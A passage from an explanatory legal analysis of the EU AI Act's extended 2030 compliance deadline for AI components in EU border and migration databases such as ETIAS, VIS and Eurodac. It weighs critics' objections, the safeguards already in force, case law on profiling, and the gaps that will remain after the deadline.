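- If eu-LISA supplies it on or after 2 December 2027, they must comply from the start.

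eu-LISA and Frontex would therefore need to record when each component was ready for real use and who had accepted it. The date of the public launch would not be enough.

The deadline matters only if the software is AI, and a plain filter for the ETIAS risk indicators probably is not. A similar filter for the indicators in the revised VIS probably is not AI either, but any new AI component in that upgrade would have to meet the cut-off on its own, regardless of how old VIS is.

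## What do critics object to, and how well do their objections hold?

Critics of the extended deadline include the EU's data protection authorities and a coalition of digital-rights and migrants' rights groups. They are right that people recorded in the databases must wait years for some useful protections. Some overstate this by calling the databases entirely exempt from the Act, when its bans already apply and so does much other law. Several of the critics' strongest objections concern gaps that will remain after 2030.

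### What can wait, and what applies now

Operators of a high-risk component that meets the cut-off date can put off most of the Act's safeguards until 31 December 2030. The table lists the main safeguards, each beside the closest rule already in force.

| Postponed duty | What it requires | Closest rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider looks for risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life and reduces them | Data protection impact assessment |
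| Data quality | The provider uses relevant, representative training and test data and checks them for bias | No close equivalent for training data |
| Logging | The system automatically records events that help to trace faults | Records of who searched a database and when |
| Human oversight | Staff can understand, question and override the output | Limits on fully automated decisions |
| Accuracy | The provider tests and declares the system's accuracy and protects it against errors and attacks | Accuracy limits in some database rules, such as those for the EES |
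| Registration | Providers and public-sector deployers enter the system in an EU register | Data protection records, which need not describe the AI |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies work out before first use whom the system could harm, and how | Data protection impact assessment |
| Right to an explanation | The deployer explains the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects someone | Access to one's own data; reasons for a refusal |

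Suppose a Eurodac search wrongly matches an asylum seeker in Belgium with fingerprints from Italy, and Belgian officials decide to transfer him to Italy. He can already ask to see his data, have the error corrected and challenge the transfer in court. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would add a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in the decision. The other postponed duties would require the provider to test for such errors beforehand and document the results.

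Three data protection laws cover most of the databases' users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most national authorities, a separate directive covers police work, and Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 applies to EU bodies such as eu-LISA. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 2(7) of the AI Act but kept the rule that the Act does not affect these laws, apart from narrow exceptions for bias checks and supervised testing.

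Data protection law is weaker on how a supplier designs and tests its software. This is because the organisation responsible for personal data is usually the user of an AI system, and the user may know little about how the supplier built it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS made this point in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). A data protection assessment can also be narrower than a fundamental rights assessment. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that most data protection assessments concentrate on data security in practice.

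The databases' own laws fill some of the gaps. The ETIAS regulation bans automatic refusals, grants a right of appeal and sets up a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board to advise on the risk indicators. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all these laws and protects privacy, personal data, equal treatment and access to a court. The EDPS supervises eu-LISA and Frontex, while national data protection authorities supervise the police forces, consulates and border guards that use the systems.

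eu-LISA does not have to wait until 2030 to look for bias. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let providers of high-risk AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The conditions are tight: other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and no other party may have access to the sensitive data. That last condition could make it hard for eu-LISA to involve an outside supplier in the tests.

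### The regulators' objection

The EDPB and EDPS objected in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its proposal. The proposal allowed 24 months before the Act began to apply and exempted database components introduced up to 12 months after that. The two bodies thought it wrong to exempt existing systems "for an even longer period of time" and wanted the requirements to apply from the Act's general start date.

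They did accept that older systems could comply "after a certain implementation phase". They probably meant the 24 months to be that phase, which would make this consistent with their demand for an immediate start.

Lawmakers accepted the objection in principle and replaced the permanent exemption with a deadline, but they set it later than the regulators wanted. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so operators of a qualifying component have almost four years and five months extra.

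Lawmakers also did not adopt a request from the EDPB and EDPS to consider changes in outside threats, such as new cyberattacks or attempts to deceive the software, when deciding whether an older system should come under the Act. The idea was sensible for border databases. For example, someone can blend two people's faces into one passport photograph so that both can travel on the same document. If such forgeries improve, matching software can become less safe even if its design stays the same.

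In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), on the proposed Omnibus, the two bodies recalled their 2021 objection and warned that a later cut-off would let more high-risk systems escape the rules as "legacy" systems. Their warning concerned Article 111(2), and they mentioned neither the Annex X databases nor Article 111(1). This omission does not mean they had come to accept the database deadline, since the Omnibus left that deadline unchanged and the opinion covered only selected amendments.

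### Do migrants lose protection where they need it most?

Civil-society groups made a broader complaint when the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. In *A dangerous precedent*, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition accused lawmakers of creating a separate and weaker legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities. One of its examples was that AI in Eurodac, SIS and ETIAS would not have to comply until 2030.

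Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital-rights group, made the same argument in Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. EDRi repeated in *One year of the AI Act* (2025) that the law had failed to protect "people on the move" adequately. Access Now, EDRi and Statewatch all belong to the coalition, so these statements of its position are not independent findings.

The critics' position has a sound basis. An asylum seeker who distrusts Eurodac has no alternative to it, unlike a bank customer, who can often switch banks. An error can lead to detention or removal from the country, and many of the people affected have little money for a lawyer and no vote in the EU. These are reasons to give them safeguards earlier than other people, or at least no later.

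The deadline itself is weaker evidence of a separate framework. It gives database components only five months more than public authorities' other older high-risk systems, and it is stricter than the rule for private companies, whose older systems may never have to comply.

The coalition has a better case on the content of the rules. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders, where an authority might want to use it as a lie detector. The high-risk list in Annex III also leaves out tools that forecast migration movements. But the coalition overstated its case when it claimed that the list omits biometric identification. The list includes AI used to recognise or identify people in migration, asylum and border control, except to verify travel documents.

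EDRi and its partners criticised the Omnibus for delaying safeguards in migration and policing, among other fields. They noted the August 2030 date for public authorities but did not mention the Annex X databases or their end-of-2030 deadline. They warned that a cut-off encourages suppliers to get systems onto the market before it passes, an argument that also applies to Annex X. eu-LISA has a reason to accept software before August 2027, although there is no public evidence that it has done so.

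### Is it a "total exemption"?

In a study for Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau describe Article 111(1) as "a total exemption from the law until 2030" for the databases. They also write that the article and the rule for other older systems provide "carte blanche for all manner of practices". Taken literally, both descriptions are wrong. Article 111(1), as reproduced by Eduverse, preserves the bans in Article 5, and the extension covers only components that meet the cut-off date. Jones and Lanneau also acknowledge that data protection law and the Charter continue to apply.

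Their description is more accurate for a high-risk component that does nothing the Act bans, because its operators have almost no duties under the Act before the deadline and the bans do little to limit ordinary migration control. Jones and Lanneau point out that the ban on predicting crime purely from profiling or personality traits does not extend to immigration, asylum or border control as such. They report that the EDPS found the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing in light of EU case law.

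The ban on predicting crime could still affect ETIAS, which screens for security risks as well as illegal immigration. The ban could well cover an AI tool that used only nationality, age and occupation to predict that an applicant would commit a terrorist offence. Having an official check the result would not necessarily make the tool lawful, because the exception covers tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A tool that predicted only whether an applicant would overstay a visa-free visit would probably fall outside the ban where overstaying is not a crime.

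"Temporary exemption from the high-risk rules" would be a more accurate description. It would also make clear that critics must show other laws don't provide the same safeguards in the meantime. This is fairly easy to show for the testing of training data and for the AI register, but harder for human review and appeals, which existing law already covers in some detail.

### Profiling before the safeguards arrive

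Jones and Lanneau regard the profiling of travellers in ETIAS and VIS as perhaps the most invasive use of AI announced for the databases. Critics fear that it will entrench discrimination before the Act's safeguards apply. The indicators used for profiling must not be based on race or religion, but nationality and place of residence can act as proxies for both.

Past decisions can also distort the statistics behind the indicators. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 ETIAS applications, and 100 people in each group would overstay. An indicator flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Officials examine the first group and correctly refuse 80 of the 100, while the software approves the whole second group automatically. The refusal rate is 0.8% for the first group and zero for the second, so the indicator looks justified even though both groups would overstay at the same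 rate.

Records of actual departures would reveal the mistake, because in this example the EES would show 20 overstayers from the first group and 100 from the second. Indicators based on overstaying are therefore safer than those based on earlier refusals, provided that the EES records departures reliably.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar kind of screening in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19). It concerned the directive under which police compare airline passengers' data with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It reasoned that officials might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy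 in court. The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had rejected at least five out of every six automated matches.

The Court was interpreting the passenger-data directive, so its judgment does not directly settle what ETIAS or VIS may do. But it relied heavily on Charter rights that also apply to those systems. If ETIAS rewrote its own risk indicators, that would probably be unlawful for the same reasons, regardless of the AI Act's deadlines.

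The judgment does not clearly rule out the kind of tool the consultants suggested in 2022, which would propose indicators for officials to approve. If such a tool counted as high-risk, the Act's duties on data quality and bias would be valuable, and Article 111(1) could postpone them. The critics' fear is most justified here, although no such tool is known to be in use. It is less justified for a plain filter. Such a filter can discriminate, but it is probably not AI, in which case an earlier deadline would not help the people it flags.

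### The case for more time

The official justification in Recital 177, especially its appeal to continuity, has a reasonable engineering basis. The shared Biometric Matching Service (sBMS) serves several databases at once, and a fault could delay visa offices and border crossings across Europe. Templates from different matching programs are usually incompatible, so a new program might have to reprocess hundreds of millions of stored images. Engineers would then have to test it alongside the old one before switching.

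The reasons for the Omnibus give less support to the extended deadline. The shortage of technical standards and national authorities affects all high-risk AI, so it does not explain why the databases need another three years.

The engineering argument also applies to only some of the postponed duties. Adding logging functions or retraining a model means changing a live system, but registering the system, assessing its effects on fundamental rights or explaining a decision usually does not. Lawmakers could have required these three steps earlier and left the technical changes until 2030. In 2026, the EDPB and EDPS suggested something similar for high-risk AI in general, asking lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as those on transparency.

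### Limits that will remain after 2030

The public will not be able to look up the components even when they comply. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 49*, the registration rule, high-risk AI for policing, migration, asylum and border control goes into a non-public section of the EU register. Providers do not have to describe the system's input data and operating logic there, and deployers do not have to include the summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment that other public bodies must supply.

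Article 49 gives only the Commission and certain national authorities access to the closed section. It does not name the EDPS, even though the EDPS supervises eu-LISA. The EDPS can demand information from the agency directly, so the omission should not prevent an investigation, but it makes routine monitoring more awkward. Underfunding may be a greater obstacle. The EDPB and EDPS warned in 2021 that the EDPS would need far more funds and staff for its new role, and Jones and Lanneau describe the national data protection authorities as underfunded.

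Secrecy will also affect the people officials make decisions about. Article 86 allows EU or national law to restrict the right to an explanation, and police and migration authorities are likely to rely on such restrictions. For most migration AI, the provider checks compliance itself, without an outside assessor. The EDPS can fine an EU agency up to €750,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, while a company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

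Jones and Lanneau go too far in concluding that people who apply from outside the EU, as most visa and ETIAS applicants do, get none of the Act's protections. Article 2 covers affected people "located in the Union", but providers and deployers must test a system, check its data and provide human oversight wherever the applicant lives. Applicants abroad would benefit from these duties as much as applicants in the EU.

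The applicant in Lima may lack a personal right to an explanation under Article 86. Data protection law could provide a partial substitute, because it binds EU authorities wherever the person concerned is. She could also appeal against a refusal, but she would have to do so from another continent, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved in the decision.
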